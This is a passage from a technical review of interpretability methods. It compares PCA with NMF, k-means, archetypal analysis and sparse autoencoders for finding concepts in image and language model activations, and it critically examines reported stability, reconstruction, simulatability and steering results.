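- Out-of-distribution (OOD) score: how far a reconstruction is from the closest original activation, measured with a method called Deep-KNN.

Each cell below gives the results for EfficientNetV2, ResNet50 and MobileNetV2, in that order. Lower is better except for sparsity.

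| Measure | PCA | k-means | NMF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative error | 0.60 / 0.54 / 0.73 | 0.72 / 0.66 / 0.84 | 0.63 / 0.57 / 0.75 |
| Sparsity | 0.00 / 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.95 / 0.95 / 0.95 | 0.68 / 0.44 / 0.64 |
| Stability | 0.41 / 0.38 / 0.43 | 0.07 / 0.08 / 0.04 | 0.17 / 0.14 / 0.16 |
| "FID" | 0.47 / 0.17 / 0.24 | 0.46 / 0.21 / 0.33 | 0.38 / 0.21 / 0.24 |
| OOD score | 2.44 / 0.36 / 0.16 | 1.76 / 0.29 / 0.15 | 1.98 / 0.29 / 0.15 |

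PCA had the lowest error, as expected from the Eckart–Young theorem. NMF's error was only 3 to 6% higher than PCA's, while that of k-means was 15 to 22% higher. NMF's codes were also much sparser than PCA's. With 20 concepts, the average NMF code used about 6 in EfficientNetV2, 11 in ResNet50 and 7 in MobileNetV2, while PCA used all 20. This sparsity is probably the best argument for NMF in the table, since a person has fewer concepts to consider for each image.

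No method had the best "FID" on every network. PCA did best on ResNet50, tied with NMF on MobileNetV2 and came last by a small margin on EfficientNetV2. k-means reduces the whole distribution to a few points, which worsens its score.

Fel and colleagues conclude that NMF offers the best balance, and they use it for the rest of their paper. They also compared the methods on successive blocks of ResNet50 and found that the last block generally scored best.

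### Is PCA really so unstable?

PCA has by far the worst stability scores. Components with nearly equal variances can show real instability, as the Davis–Kahan bound shows, but the stability measure may also exaggerate it.

Fel and colleagues say that a stable method should return the same concepts up to a change of order. They don't mention changes of sign, which are equally harmless in PCA because v and −v are the same component. Suppose the score is one minus the cosine similarity, which would fit the rule that lower is better. If PCA found the same 20 axes in two subsets but with random signs, about half of the components would be reversed. A reversed component would score 2 against its counterpart, so the matching algorithm would usually pair it with a perpendicular component instead, for a score of 1. The other half would score 0, and the average would be about 0.5.

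PCA's reported scores were between 0.38 and 0.43, so sign flips alone could produce instability of this size. Whether they did depends on the software, because some programs set signs by a fixed rule, such as making the largest entry positive, which prevents most flips when the component hardly changes. Recomputing the scores with the absolute value of each cosine would show whether sign flips were the cause.

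The measure also favours k-means and NMF. ReLU activations from one class usually share a large average, and every k-means centre includes it. Centres at (10, 2) and (10, 4) might stand for quite different groups, yet their cosine similarity is 0.98. Swapping one for the other would add only 0.02 to the stability score, whereas swapping two principal components adds 1. NMF vectors have no negative entries, so their similarity can't be negative either. A fairer test would subtract the class average from the k-means centres before comparing them. NMF and k-means may well be more stable than PCA, but these numbers don't show by how much.

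### Do negative values explain the out-of-distribution scores?

The largest difference in OOD scores is on EfficientNetV2, where PCA scored 2.44, NMF 1.98 and k-means 1.76. Fel and colleagues suggest that PCA's negative values may hurt its score. This makes sense for ResNet50, which uses ReLU, and MobileNetV2, which uses a ReLU capped at 6, because neither function can output a negative number.

But the standard version of EfficientNetV2 uses a different function, SiLU, which multiplies x by 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). For negative inputs, SiLU returns small negative numbers, down to about −0.28. Real activations in this network can therefore be slightly negative, even after averaging over positions, and only values below −0.28 are impossible. If impossible signs were the main cause, we would expect a bigger gap on the two ReLU networks, but on MobileNetV2 there is almost none (0.16 against 0.15). NMF is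 also at a disadvantage on EfficientNetV2, because it can't reproduce the negative entries.

Part of the gap is probably due to scale. A distance doubles if every activation doubles, and all three methods have scores several times higher on EfficientNetV2 than on the other networks. In relative terms, PCA's score was 23% above NMF's on EfficientNetV2, nearly the same as the 24% on ResNet50, and 7% above it on MobileNetV2. The gap between PCA and k-means is still larger on EfficientNetV2 in relative terms, at 39%. One could measure the contribution of negative values directly by replacing PCA's impossible entries with the nearest possible ones and recomputing the scores.

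A low OOD score is also weaker evidence than it seems. In a round cloud with many dimensions, two random points are about 1.4 times as far from each other as either is from the mean. A method that replaced every activation with the mean could therefore score better than a fresh sample of real activations, even if the network never produced anything near the mean. k-means benefits from this because its reconstructions are averages. On all three networks, it had the highest reconstruction error but the lowest or joint lowest OOD score.

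We also can't compare the OOD scores with the "FID" values, because the two measures must use different scales or different definitions of distance. If they used the same ones, the OOD score, which is the average distance from a reconstruction to its nearest activation, couldn't exceed the "FID", which is a Wasserstein distance. Moving the reconstructions onto the original activations takes each one at least as far as its nearest activation. But PCA's OOD score on EfficientNetV2 is more than five times its "FID".

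### Can people understand the concepts?

None of the five measures tests whether people can recognise the concepts. Fel and colleagues address this by showing the three most important concepts for the class "rabbit" in ResNet50, each illustrated by its highest-scoring image crops. They consider the NMF concepts particularly interpretable, but this is their own judgement of a single class.

Human studies from the papers that introduced ICE and CRAFT, two earlier methods based on non-negative matrix factorization (NMF), have also been cited as evidence that NMF is interpretable. These studies are an important reason NMF became popular for image classifiers despite its higher error. However, the ICE study may have put PCA at a disadvantage by showing people only one end of each component.

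### Activations as sums of convex regions

*Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, ICLR 2026) makes the most ambitious argument for convex methods. It studies DINOv2, a vision model that Meta trained on unlabelled images, and proposes that the model's activations are sums of points from several convex regions. One region might represent kinds of animal, another colours and another textures. The activation for a patch of a brown rabbit would then be the sum of a point near "rabbit" in the first region, one near "brown" in the second and one near "fluffy" in the third. The corners of each region are archetypes. On this view, a concept is a landmark or the area around it, rather than a direction that extends without limit.

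Mathematicians call the set of all such sums a Minkowski sum, hence the name Minkowski representation hypothesis. If one region is the line segment from (0, 0) to (2, 0) and the other is the segment from (0, 0) to (0, 1), their Minkowski sum is a rectangle 2 units wide and 1 unit high. If two inputs swap one segment's contribution, both resulting points stay in the rectangle. This is the favourable case from the previous section, in which the activations fill a box.

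The idea comes partly from how attention works. DINOv2 divides an image into patches and represents each as a token. An attention head updates a token by taking a weighted average of vectors computed from all the tokens, with non-negative weights that sum to one, so the head's output lies in the convex hull of those vectors. A layer has several heads. It applies a linear transformation to each head's output and adds the results. Fel, Wang and colleagues prove that this total lies in a Minkowski sum of convex hulls.

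The proof is correct, but it doesn't fully establish the hypothesis. The hypothesis requires one set of archetypes for the whole layer, but a head averages different vectors for every image, so the corners of its hull change too. A token's activation also contains contributions from earlier layers and from parts of the network other than attention.

Fel, Wang and colleagues empirically tested the simplest case, a single convex region, which is ordinary archetypal analysis. They compared it with a sparse autoencoder (SAE) that used 8 of its 32,000 concepts per token and kept its dictionary vectors within the convex hull of real activations. With about ten archetypes per image, archetypal analysis reconstructed the tokens at least as well as the SAE. They find this striking because a random point in a high-dimensional space is very unlikely to fall within the hull of a few others, but they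 describe the evidence as preliminary.

The two methods had different tasks, however, because the SAE had to use one dictionary for all images, while archetypal analysis fitted ten new 768-entry vectors to each image. Archetypes fitted to separate images also don't form a common list of concepts, since an archetype in one image may have no counterpart in another.

PCA would be a more informative baseline here. As argued above, nine principal components fitted to the same image must have a squared error at least as low as that of ten archetypes. So the result shows that the tokens of one image lie close to a flat, low-dimensional space, but not that they form a convex shape within it. The paper's PCA plots also suggest low dimensionality, since a few components per image explained most of the variance. Evidence for convexity would have to show that the archetypes do nearly as well as the nine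 components, even though the archetypes' coefficients can't be negative and must sum to one.

A second experiment followed paths between pairs of tokens. Straight lines soon left the region where real tokens lie, while paths that hopped between neighbouring tokens stayed close to it. The hopping paths were almost guaranteed to stay close, because every hop lands on a real token. The straight-line result is harder to reconcile with the hypothesis than the researchers suggest, because a Minkowski sum of convex regions is itself convex and so contains the straight line between any two of its points. The hypothesis fits only if different tokens draw on different regions, or if real tokens occupy only part of the sum. A longer preprint from Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) allows for the first possibility by describing a union of such sums, one for each pattern of attention. But a union of convex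 sets can have gaps and bends, in which case a reconstruction can stay within the overall convex hull and still leave the manifold.

Certain archetypes also tended to be active together. Reordering the archetypes by clustering produced distinct blocks in the table of joint activity, as one would expect if each block belonged to a separate region. But this is suggestive at most, because clustering tends to bring out blocks in any such table.

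Even if the hypothesis is true, archetypal analysis of a single layer can't recover the regions. Fel, Wang and colleagues prove that the same Minkowski sum can generally arise from different sets of regions, so the activations look the same whichever set produced them. For example, a square with corners at (0, 0) and (2, 2) is the sum of a horizontal and a vertical segment, each of length 2, but also the sum of two squares with sides of length 1. They suggest using attention weights and activations from earlier layers to tell such cases apart. None of the decompositions compared here, including PCA, does this.

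## How much better do sparse autoencoders reconstruct activations?

Clustering, NMF and archetypal analysis usually reconstruct activations less accurately than PCA in exchange for other benefits. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are more accurate than PCA, often by a wide margin. With 64 coefficients per token, SAEs trained on nine language models left about a quarter to half as much variance unexplained as PCA did. This is consistent with the Eckart–Young theorem, which only compares dictionaries of the same size.

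### How a TopK autoencoder works

An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to reproduce its input. Its encoder turns an activation into a code, and its decoder turns the code back into an approximate activation. In a classic autoencoder, the code is shorter than the input. If the encoder and decoder are both linear, such a network can't reconstruct activations better than PCA, as Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) note in *Position*, which argues for using sparse autoencoders to discover unknown concepts.

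Peng and colleagues explain that an SAE's code can be longer than the activation because a whole dataset may contain very many concepts, but that only a few of the code's entries can be non-zero for any one input.

A common design is the TopK SAE, which computes the code u and the reconstruction â as follows:

u = TopK(ReLU(W(a − μ − b) + e))

â = μ + b + Vu

- The encoder subtracts the mean μ and a learned offset b from the activation a.
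- It multiplies the result by W, which has one row for each dictionary vector, and adds a second learned offset, e. This gives one score per dictionary vector.
- ReLU replaces negative scores with zero. TopK then keeps the K largest scores and sets the rest to zero.
- The decoder adds up the chosen dictionary vectors, the columns of V, in the amounts given by the code, and then adds the offset b and the mean.

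W and V are separate matrices, so an SAE, unlike PCA, can detect a concept with one vector and rebuild it with another.

Unlike PCA, which needs one matrix decomposition, an SAE has to be trained. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) collected five million activations per model from Wikipedia text. They adjusted W, V and the offsets over 20,000 steps to reduce the squared error, using 4,096 activations at each step and rescaling the dictionary vectors to length one afterwards. Each dictionary had four times as many vectors as the layer had dimensions, and K was 64. Instead of fixing K, other SAEs use a penalty proportional to the sum of the code's entries, which pushes many of them to zero.

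### Rank and sparsity

The Eckart–Young theorem applies when the rank of the whole dataset's reconstruction is limited, whereas TopK limits the number of coefficients for each input. For example, each input in the case of three concepts at 120 degrees contains exactly one concept, but PCA with one component leaves half of the variance unexplained, and no other rank-one approximation leaves less.

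Suppose an SAE has these three concepts as its dictionary, with K = 1, W = Vᵀ and no offsets. For an input that contains c₂, the encoder's scores are −0.5, 1 and −0.5. ReLU and TopK leave (0, 1, 0), and the decoder returns c₂ exactly. The other two concepts work the same way, so the error is zero. Both methods use one coefficient per input, but the SAE's reconstructions point in three directions that span the plane, so they have rank two. PCA would also be exact with two components.

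The same applies to a real layer. An activation in GPT-2 has 768 entries, and Delisle and Tan's SAE for this model has 3,072 dictionary vectors. PCA with all 768 components has no error, so it still reconstructs best when the rank is the same. The SAE does better when each method can use only 64 coefficients per token, because it can use a different set of 64 vectors for each token, out of roughly 10¹³⁴ possible sets, while PCA always uses the same 64.

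### What a fair comparison has to match

Even with the same number of coefficients per input, the SAE still has an advantage, because its code also records which dictionary vectors it used. Specifying 64 vectors out of 3,072 takes about 444 bits, equivalent to 28 extra PCA coefficients if each is stored in 16 bits. A person reading the SAE's codes also has to know what 3,072 vectors mean, instead of 64 for PCA. On the other hand, PCA's coefficients can be negative, so one vector covers both ends of an axis, while an SAE may need two.

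Both methods should also subtract the same mean. A method that has to use a coefficient to represent the mean has fewer left for everything else. The error measure, the fraction of variance unexplained, divides the squared reconstruction error by the squared distance of the activations from their mean. If we measured distance from the origin instead, a mean far from the origin would increase the denominator and make both methods look more accurate.

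An SAE has millions of parameters and could overfit its training sample, so ideally one measures the error on new text. A fair comparison also treats the first principal component the same way for both methods, because in many language models it accounts for nearly all the variance.

### Massive activations

Massive activations are extremely large values in a few entries of the activation at a few tokens, often including the first token of a text. Early layers produce them, and they help create attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a large share of the model's attention regardless of their content.

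These values dominate the variance. In the middle layers that Delisle and Tan studied, the first component accounted for between 70% and 99.9% of it. In GPT-2, its share was 97%, but this fell to 4% when they left out the first token of every text and refitted PCA. In Llama 3.1 8B, it fell from 97% to 3%. The first component in these two models therefore mostly separates the first token from the others. In Qwen 2.5 7B, it still accounted for 99.7% without the first tokens, so that model's massive activations must occur at later tokens too.

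Llama's predictions depend on this component. Replacing every token's score with the overall average raised the prediction loss from 2.60 to 4.61. But replacing each score with the average for the token's position in the text left the loss at 2.60, so the score seems to give Llama little information beyond the token's position.

Such a large component makes the usual error measure almost useless. If the first component covers a share w of the variance, then

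total unexplained = w × (unexplained along the first component) + (1 − w) × (unexplained elsewhere)

SAEs reconstruct the first component almost perfectly, and the other components hold so little of the total variance that even large errors in them barely change the total explained. For Qwen, Delisle and Tan's SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the first component unexplained. Using total variance would also make the difference between SAEs and PCA look small. For GPT-2, PCA with 65 components would explain about 98.3% of the total, against 99.6% for the SAE. The comparison below therefore counts only errors outside the first component.

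### PCA and SAEs at 64 coefficients

Delisle and Tan tested two forms of PCA. Fixed PCA uses components 2 to 65 for every token. Adaptive PCA chooses from all components except the first, and for each token it uses the 64 whose scores are furthest from zero. Because the components are perpendicular, this is the best possible choice of 64. For six of the nine models, the table gives the fraction of the variance outside the first component that each method left unexplained.

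| Model | Fixed PCA | Adaptive PCA | Standard SAE | SAE without the first component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| GPT-2 | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.21 |

The standard SAE is at a slight disadvantage because its 64 coefficients also have to cover the first component, which doesn't count toward PCA's total. To remove this disadvantage, the researchers trained the SAEs in the last column with the first component subtracted, then added it back to the reconstruction. They call this bypass. Bypass makes a big difference only for Qwen. At tokens with massive activations, the standard SAEs for Qwen, GPT-2 and Pythia-1.4B used about 63 of their 64 coefficients for vectors that pointed partly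 along the first component.

All the figures in the table come from activations in the SAEs' training data. This can't explain the gap, because the standard SAEs' errors on new text differed from those in the table by at most 0.014.

SAEs also keep their advantage when the bits needed to specify the vectors are counted. In a separate experiment on GPT-2, SAEs with only 32 coefficients per token left 0.18 unexplained on new text, while fixed PCA left 0.54. At 16 bits per coefficient, the SAE code takes about 765 bits, including the choice of vectors, and the PCA code takes 1,024. At 8 bits per coefficient, the two codes are about the same length. These lengths exclude the SAE dictionary, which is 48 times as large as that of fixed PCA but has to be stored only once.

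### What the choice per token recovers

Adaptive PCA shows how much of the SAE's advantage comes just from using different vectors for different tokens. It closes 45% of the gap between fixed PCA and the standard SAE for GPT-2, 24% for Llama, and from 23% to 57% across the nine models.

The rest of the gap must come from the dictionary. Selecting a few principal components for each input works poorly because PCA's codes are dense, so even the best 64 scores leave out many small contributions. In the 120-degree example, suppose the components are (1, 0) and (0, 1) and we keep the larger score for each input. This reproduces c₁ exactly but turns c₂ into (0, 0.87). On average, 17% of the variance remains unexplained, compared with 50% for fixed PCA and none for the SAE.

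An SAE's dictionary has more vectors than PCA's, and its vectors are better suited to sparse codes. The second difference probably matters more, because when Delisle and Tan halved the GPT-2 dictionary to 1,536 vectors, the unexplained fraction rose only from 0.15 to 0.18. But that dictionary is still twice as large as the full set of principal components, so the experiment doesn't settle the question. Choosing 64 ICA components per token would be a more direct test, since ICA has no more vectors than PCA but tends to find axes on which most scores are small.

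These comparisons measure only squared error, not how much better the language model predicts the next word with SAE reconstructions than with PCA reconstructions.

### Dictionaries that change with the seed

PCA run twice on the same data gives essentially the same components. An SAE starts from random numbers set by a seed, and a different seed gives a different dictionary. Delisle and Tan counted a vector as shared if another run contained a vector with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. In their nine models, between 47% and 66% of the vectors in a standard SAE were shared. They cite an earlier study by Paulo and Belrose that found only about 30% for SAEs trained on Llama 3 8B.

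Delisle and Tan found that in GPT-2, the vectors with the largest effect on the model's loss were less stable across runs than average. They ranked the vectors by how much the loss rose when they deleted each one from the reconstruction. About 47 of the top 50 had no match in another run, compared with about 27 expected among 50 vectors picked at random.

The first principal component causes much of this. Let v be its direction, and let t be a unit vector perpendicular to it. An SAE could represent v with a single dictionary vector, but it could also use two:

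d₁ = 0.5v + 0.87t, d₂ = 0.5v − 0.87t

Their sum is v. Another run might use a different perpendicular vector in place of t, and its pair would then have a cosine similarity of only 0.25 to this one. TopK does not favor any of these solutions over the others as long as they fit within the K coefficients. Deleting d₁ removes half of v and also leaves −0.87t uncancelled, so d₁ looks very important. In four models where this was tested, deleting only the part of each top vector that lay outside the first component caused 88% to 100% of the damage.

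A penalty on coefficient size discourages such pairs, because d₁ and d₂ need coefficients that add up to 2, while v alone needs 1. With a penalty of this kind, the share of GPT-2's top 50 vectors that recurred in other runs rose from 6% to 95%, with almost no change in reconstruction error. Bypass raised that share to 73%.

But neither remedy makes the whole dictionary reproducible. With bypass, the overall sharing rate was still between 44% and 68%. A stronger penalty can increase sharing but make reconstruction worse. In Pythia-1.4B, one setting raised overall sharing from 63% to 79% and the unexplained fraction from 0.228 to 0.234. A setting ten times as strong raised sharing to 93% but also raised the unexplained fraction to 0.54.

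### Archetypal SAEs

Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) address the same problem for image models in *Archetypal SAE*. Their stability score is the average cosine similarity after the same kind of matching as in the earlier comparison of PCA, k-means and NMF, but here higher is better and 1 means the dictionaries are identical. TopK SAEs trained on DINOv2 with different seeds scored about 0.5. As a first approximation, Fel and colleagues take this to mean that half of the concepts reappear when the seed changes and half are new. An average of 0.5 could also mean that most concepts reappear in a noticeably altered form.

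Their remedy borrows a constraint from archetypal analysis: every dictionary vector must be a weighted average of real activations, and so lie inside their convex hull. With hundreds of millions of tokens, learning a weight for every activation isn't feasible, so the researchers first reduced the data to 32,000 k-means centres. If C holds these centres as rows, the dictionary vectors are the rows of

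D = SC

where the weights in each row of S are non-negative and sum to one. Training changes S but not C. The averages of cluster centres can't reach the outermost points of the data, so a relaxed version adds a small correction to each vector:

D = SC + Λ

Each row of Λ can have a length of at most δ. The encoder and TopK work as before.

The table shows results for DINOv2 with 2,000 concepts, of which about 10% were active for each input. R² is the fraction of variance explained. The last column is one minus the cosine similarity between each dictionary vector and its closest real activation, averaged over the dictionary, so lower values mean the dictionary vectors are closer to the data.

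| Method | R² | Stability | Distance of dictionary vectors from data |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK SAE | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| SAE with a penalty instead of TopK | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| Semi-NMF | 0.67 | 0.93 | 0.43 |
| Convex NMF | 0.55 | 0.93 | 0.09 |
| Relaxed archetypal SAE | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.06 |

The relaxed version is as stable as the two forms of NMF and explains almost as much variance as an ordinary TopK SAE. PCA isn't in the table because its codes aren't sparse.

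### Constrained vectors, unconstrained reconstructions

The strict version keeps its dictionary vectors inside the convex hull of the data, but its reconstructions can fall outside the hull because the coefficients don't have to sum to one. Fel, Lubana and colleagues therefore claim only that reconstructions stay in the cone of the data, as in convex NMF.

Even this guarantee may rule nothing out in their experiments. They standardised the activations before training, which normally includes subtracting the mean. Centred activations add up to zero, so the negative of any activation is the sum of all the others. In the 120-degree example, −c₁ = c₂ + c₃. The cone of non-negative combinations is therefore the whole space that the data spans.

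For the same reason, the hull of centred data extends some distance in every direction from the origin. The constraint therefore lets a dictionary vector point in any direction if it is short enough, and a large coefficient can make up for its short length. But the learned vectors stayed close to real activations, as the table shows.

The starting point may help explain this stability. In the published code, every dictionary vector starts at one of the k-means centres. If all the runs used the same centres in the same order, they started from the same dictionary, whereas the ordinary SAEs started from different random ones. When Delisle and Tan started just one vector of a GPT-2 SAE along the first principal component, sharing among the top 50 vectors rose from 5.5% to 68%, but reconstruction error rose by about a tenth. Training an ordinary TopK SAE from the k-means centres would show how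 much of the stability comes from the constraint.

### Do the stable dictionaries contain better concepts?

In the first of two further tests, Fel, Lubana and colleagues took the direction that an image classifier uses for each class and looked for the most similar vector in the dictionary. With 32,000 vectors, the average cosine similarity for a ResNet was 0.31 with TopK and 0.62 with the relaxed archetypal version. But with 512 vectors on another network, ConvNeXt, the version with the largest correction scored 0.12 and TopK scored 0.17. A classifier's direction for a class often resembles the average activation of that class, so this test may favour a dictionary built from averages. The k-means centres would have been a useful baseline.

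The second test did include PCA. The researchers made twelve sets of collages. Each collage showed four objects from a list of 9 to 20. They gave every method as many dictionary vectors as there were objects on the list, then checked whether some coefficient rose above a threshold exactly when a given object was present. On DINOv2, the average accuracy was 80% for PCA, 81% for both ICA and TopK, and 95% for the strict archetypal SAE.

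The lower scores are less impressive than they look because any given object is absent from most of the pictures. A method that always answered "absent" would be right about 80% of the time with 20 objects and 56% of the time with 9. The test also counts only high coefficients as signs of an object, so PCA gets no credit for separating out an object that lies at the low end of a component.

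## Which directions are more useful for explaining and changing a model?

SAEs reconstruct activations better than PCA with the same number of coefficients, but most people extract concepts to learn why a model gave a certain answer or to change what it does. PCA usually does poorly in tests of these uses. SAEs don't always do better, though, and the model's own neurons sometimes beat both.

### Predicting activations from a description

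If a direction has a clear meaning, a short description should be enough to predict when it is active. Researchers automate this test with language models. One model reads passages on which the direction has a high score and writes a description, such as "references to islands". Another model uses the description to predict the scores on new passages. The correlation between predicted and actual scores measures how well the description works.

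In an early study of SAEs in 2023, Cunningham and colleagues used this kind of test and found that SAE directions scored higher than the baselines, which included PCA and ICA. Barez and colleagues suggest that ICA may have done badly partly because classical implementations are poorly suited to network activations, a problem that Liu and Han later reduced. This doesn't explain PCA's lower score, because PCA has an exact solution and no trouble converging.

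PCA's low scores are what we would expect from components that mix many concepts. Suppose a component's score is the sum of m independent concepts with equal variance. A description that names j of them, and leads to perfect predictions of their strengths, gives a correlation of

√(j/m)

In the wolf and husky example, a description that mentions only wolves has a correlation of 0.71 with the first component. If 50 concepts contribute equally to a component, a description that names one of them has a correlation of 0.14 with it, and a description that names five has a correlation of 0.32.

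PCA may also lose some points because the describing model sees only high scores and misses the low end of the component. This matters less than mixing, since if the scores follow a bell curve, a description that predicts everything above the mean perfectly and treats everything below it as the same still gives a correlation of 0.86.

A component that scores low on this test has no short description, but the model may still use it. PCA is an easy baseline for an SAE to beat here because an SAE's codes are sparse and PCA's are dense. ICA is a harder baseline because it also tends to produce directions along which most inputs have small values.

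### Predicting a classifier's answers

Even a well-described concept may not help anyone understand the model, so Poché and colleagues test whether concepts help an observer predict a text classifier's answers, a property called simulatability. They use language models as observers because the study covers 24,560 combinations of dataset, classifier, method and prompt, far too many for human participants. Running every combination with GPT-4o-mini cost about $7.

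Each experiment has up to three stages:

- The observer reads a description of the task. It may also get a list of the concepts that matter for each class, often with the words that score highest and lowest on each one.
- In most settings, the observer then sees some texts with the classifier's answers. It may also see which concepts mattered for each text.
- The observer predicts the classifier's answers for new texts. It gets no explanations at this stage, because they would give the answers away.

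The score is the share of correct predictions. One control gives the observer no concepts, and the other uses the neurons themselves as the concepts.

An observer can do well without using the concepts by doing the classification itself. To prevent this, Poché and colleagues replaced the class names with labels such as "Class_0" in half of the settings with explanations. Explanations clearly improved GPT-4o-mini's predictions with these labels but made no detectable difference with the real names.

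Scores from different settings aren't comparable, so the researchers treated each setting as a vote. One method beats another if it scores higher in more than half of the settings, with ties counting as half a win. A method's final rank depends on how many of the others it beats or equals. The table gives the ranks with GPT-4o-mini as the observer.

| Dataset | NMF | SAE | ICA | Neurons | No explanation | PCA | SVD |
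|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies (10 professions) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 5 | 6 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 1 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 7 | 6 |
| Film reviews (Rotten Tomatoes) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 6 |
| Tweets (emotions) | 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| All settings | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |

Overall, observers did worse with PCA's concepts than with no explanation, but the result varied by dataset. PCA beat the control without explanations on biographies, where observers had to distinguish ten professions, and came last on film reviews, which have only two classes. In a smaller comparison on biographies and tweets, PCA came fifth of seven with each of three observers, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Poché and colleagues write that PCA fell below both controls in this comparison, but in their table of ranks it is above the control without explanations.

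PCA ranked below the plain neurons in every breakdown by dataset, classifier and observer, so rotating the activations onto their principal components seems to have made them harder to use.

ICA tied for second place, although its components, like PCA's, have two ends and can have negative scores. With the same k, ICA and PCA can also span the same subspace, but the researchers chose k separately for each method, so the comparison isn't exact. The most likely reason for ICA's better result is its choice of axes, which fits Liu and Han's results on sparse probing. Poché and colleagues similarly attribute the success of NMF and SAEs to non-negative concepts and sparse codes, and point out that PCA and SVD pack the information from all the texts into as few dimensions as possible.

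There is less evidence for NMF's first place than for PCA's low ranking. NMF needs non-negative activations, so Poché and colleagues fine-tuned special versions of two classifiers, DistilBERT and T5, to produce them. They tested NMF only on those two, but tested the other methods on three ordinary classifiers as well. Single neurons ranked first in the special version of DistilBERT, ahead of NMF, and second in that of T5, but fourth in the ordinary versions. The non-negative training may have made single neurons more meaningful, which would also make NMF's task easier.

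The ranks also don't show how large the differences are. A method that wins 51% of the comparisons against another gets the same credit as one that wins 99%, although most of the differences between pairs of methods were statistically significant. Poché and colleagues warn that people might rank the methods differently and that newer SAE designs would probably do better. Their observers, all models from 2024, never became good at predicting the classifiers. Stronger observers might make better use of a complicated component, but we don't know whether this would help PCA more than the other methods.

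### Detecting and steering concepts

Researchers can also test a direction by using it for concept detection or steering. In concept detection, they use the direction's score to decide whether a text contains the concept. In steering, they check whether adding the direction to the activations makes the model express the concept in its answers. AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Wu and colleagues, covers both tasks with hundreds of concepts, such as words related to fishing.

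According to Barez and colleagues, PCA did worse than most other methods, including SAEs, on both parts of AxBench. SAEs were a weak comparison, however. Probes, which are simple classifiers trained on labelled activations, detected concepts better than SAEs, and SAEs also did poorly against simple steering methods.

PCA looks better in Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, which compares several ways of constructing a steering vector. The researchers steered three language models with 8 or 9 billion parameters, adding the vector at one layer with a length of up to 100% of the activation's own. The baselines include two forms of PCA:

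- The baseline based on *Representation Engineering* subtracts the average of a contrasting group from each example of the concept, then takes the first singular vector of the result. Unlike the original method, it doesn't need pairs.
- The PCA baseline fits k components to the examples of the concept alone, after subtracting their own mean. The researchers chose k for each concept by cross-validation. Since the method adds a single vector, it has to combine the components, presumably by projecting the shift in averages onto them.

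The table shows the results for Gemma 2 9B. Each AxBench answer gets three ratings from 0 to 2, for expressing the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The score is the harmonic mean of these ratings, so a zero on any of them makes it zero. The other scores run from 0 to 100. The truthfulness score is the percentage of true answers multiplied by the percentage of informative answers, divided by 100. The personality and emotion scores are for the strongest expression of the trait that still leaves the text fluent and on task.

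| Method | Truthfulness | AxBench | Personality | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 79.5 | 0.17 | 60.7 | 23.2 |
| Prompting | 71.9 | 1.03 | 70.4 | 76.7 |
| Difference between averages | 84.8 | 0.48 | 77.2 | 78.9 |
| First singular vector | 79.9 | 0.44 | 75.8 | 78.4 |
| PCA subspace | 85.7 | 0.53 | 72.7 | 77.5 |
| Contrastive covariance steering | 92.2 | 0.84 | 82.4 | 89.4 |

The first singular vector did slightly worse than the difference between averages on all four tests. The PCA subspace did better on two and worse on two. On the other models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, the subspace beat the difference between averages on both personality and emotion, by between 1 and 6 points. So a well-chosen PCA subspace can compete with the simplest supervised method, while a single component seems to offer no advantage over it. Choosing k separately for each concept probably helped PCA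 here.

On AxBench, none of these methods worked nearly as well as simply prompting the model to focus on the concept. This study doesn't include SAEs, so it can't show whether the PCA subspace would beat them too.

### A PCA subspace can keep the wrong part

Xenos and colleagues propose contrastive covariance steering (CCS), which also projects a shift in averages onto a subspace. It chooses the subspace by a form of contrastive PCA, which searches for directions along which one dataset varies a lot and others vary little.

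Let μₜ be the average activation for the target concept and μ_G the average over all the concepts' averages. For each concept c, let S_c be the average of (a − μ_G)(a − μ_G)ᵀ over its examples. CCS then takes the k leading eigenvectors of

Sₜ − r × (average of S_c over the other concepts)

where r sets how strongly to penalise directions shared with other concepts. If W holds these eigenvectors as columns, the steering vector is

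v = WWᵀ(μₜ − μ_G)

A two-dimensional example shows the difference from PCA. Suppose the first axis represents the concept and the second represents an irrelevant topic that is common in the concept's examples. The average of these examples differs from the overall average by (2, 1), so this difference vector includes some of the topic as well as the concept. Among the concept's examples, the variance is 1 along the concept axis and 4 along the topic axis.

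PCA with one component returns (0, 1), the topic axis, because the examples differ mostly in topic. Projecting the shift onto this axis gives (0, 1), which steers the model towards the topic but not the concept. With two components, the projection keeps the whole shift, (2, 1), including the topic.

For CCS, the matrix of the target concept also includes the shift itself, so Sₜ = [5, 2; 2, 5]. If the other concepts have an average matrix of [1, 0; 0, 9], then r = 1 gives

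[5, 2; 2, 5] − [1, 0; 0, 9] = [4, 2; 2, −4]

The leading eigenvector is about (0.97, 0.23), and the steering vector is (2.12, 0.50). The ratio of concept to topic rises from 2 to about 4. With r = 3, it rises to 12.

Xenos and colleagues tested the same idea by sorting the AxBench training texts into five topics and taking about 90% of the examples from one of them. The shift from the overall average then pointed mostly along that topic's direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.85, and its AxBench score fell from 0.57 to 0.31. With CCS, the cosine similarity was 0.07 and the score was 0.54. They didn't run PCA in this experiment, but the two-dimensional example suggests that it would offer little protection against this bias.

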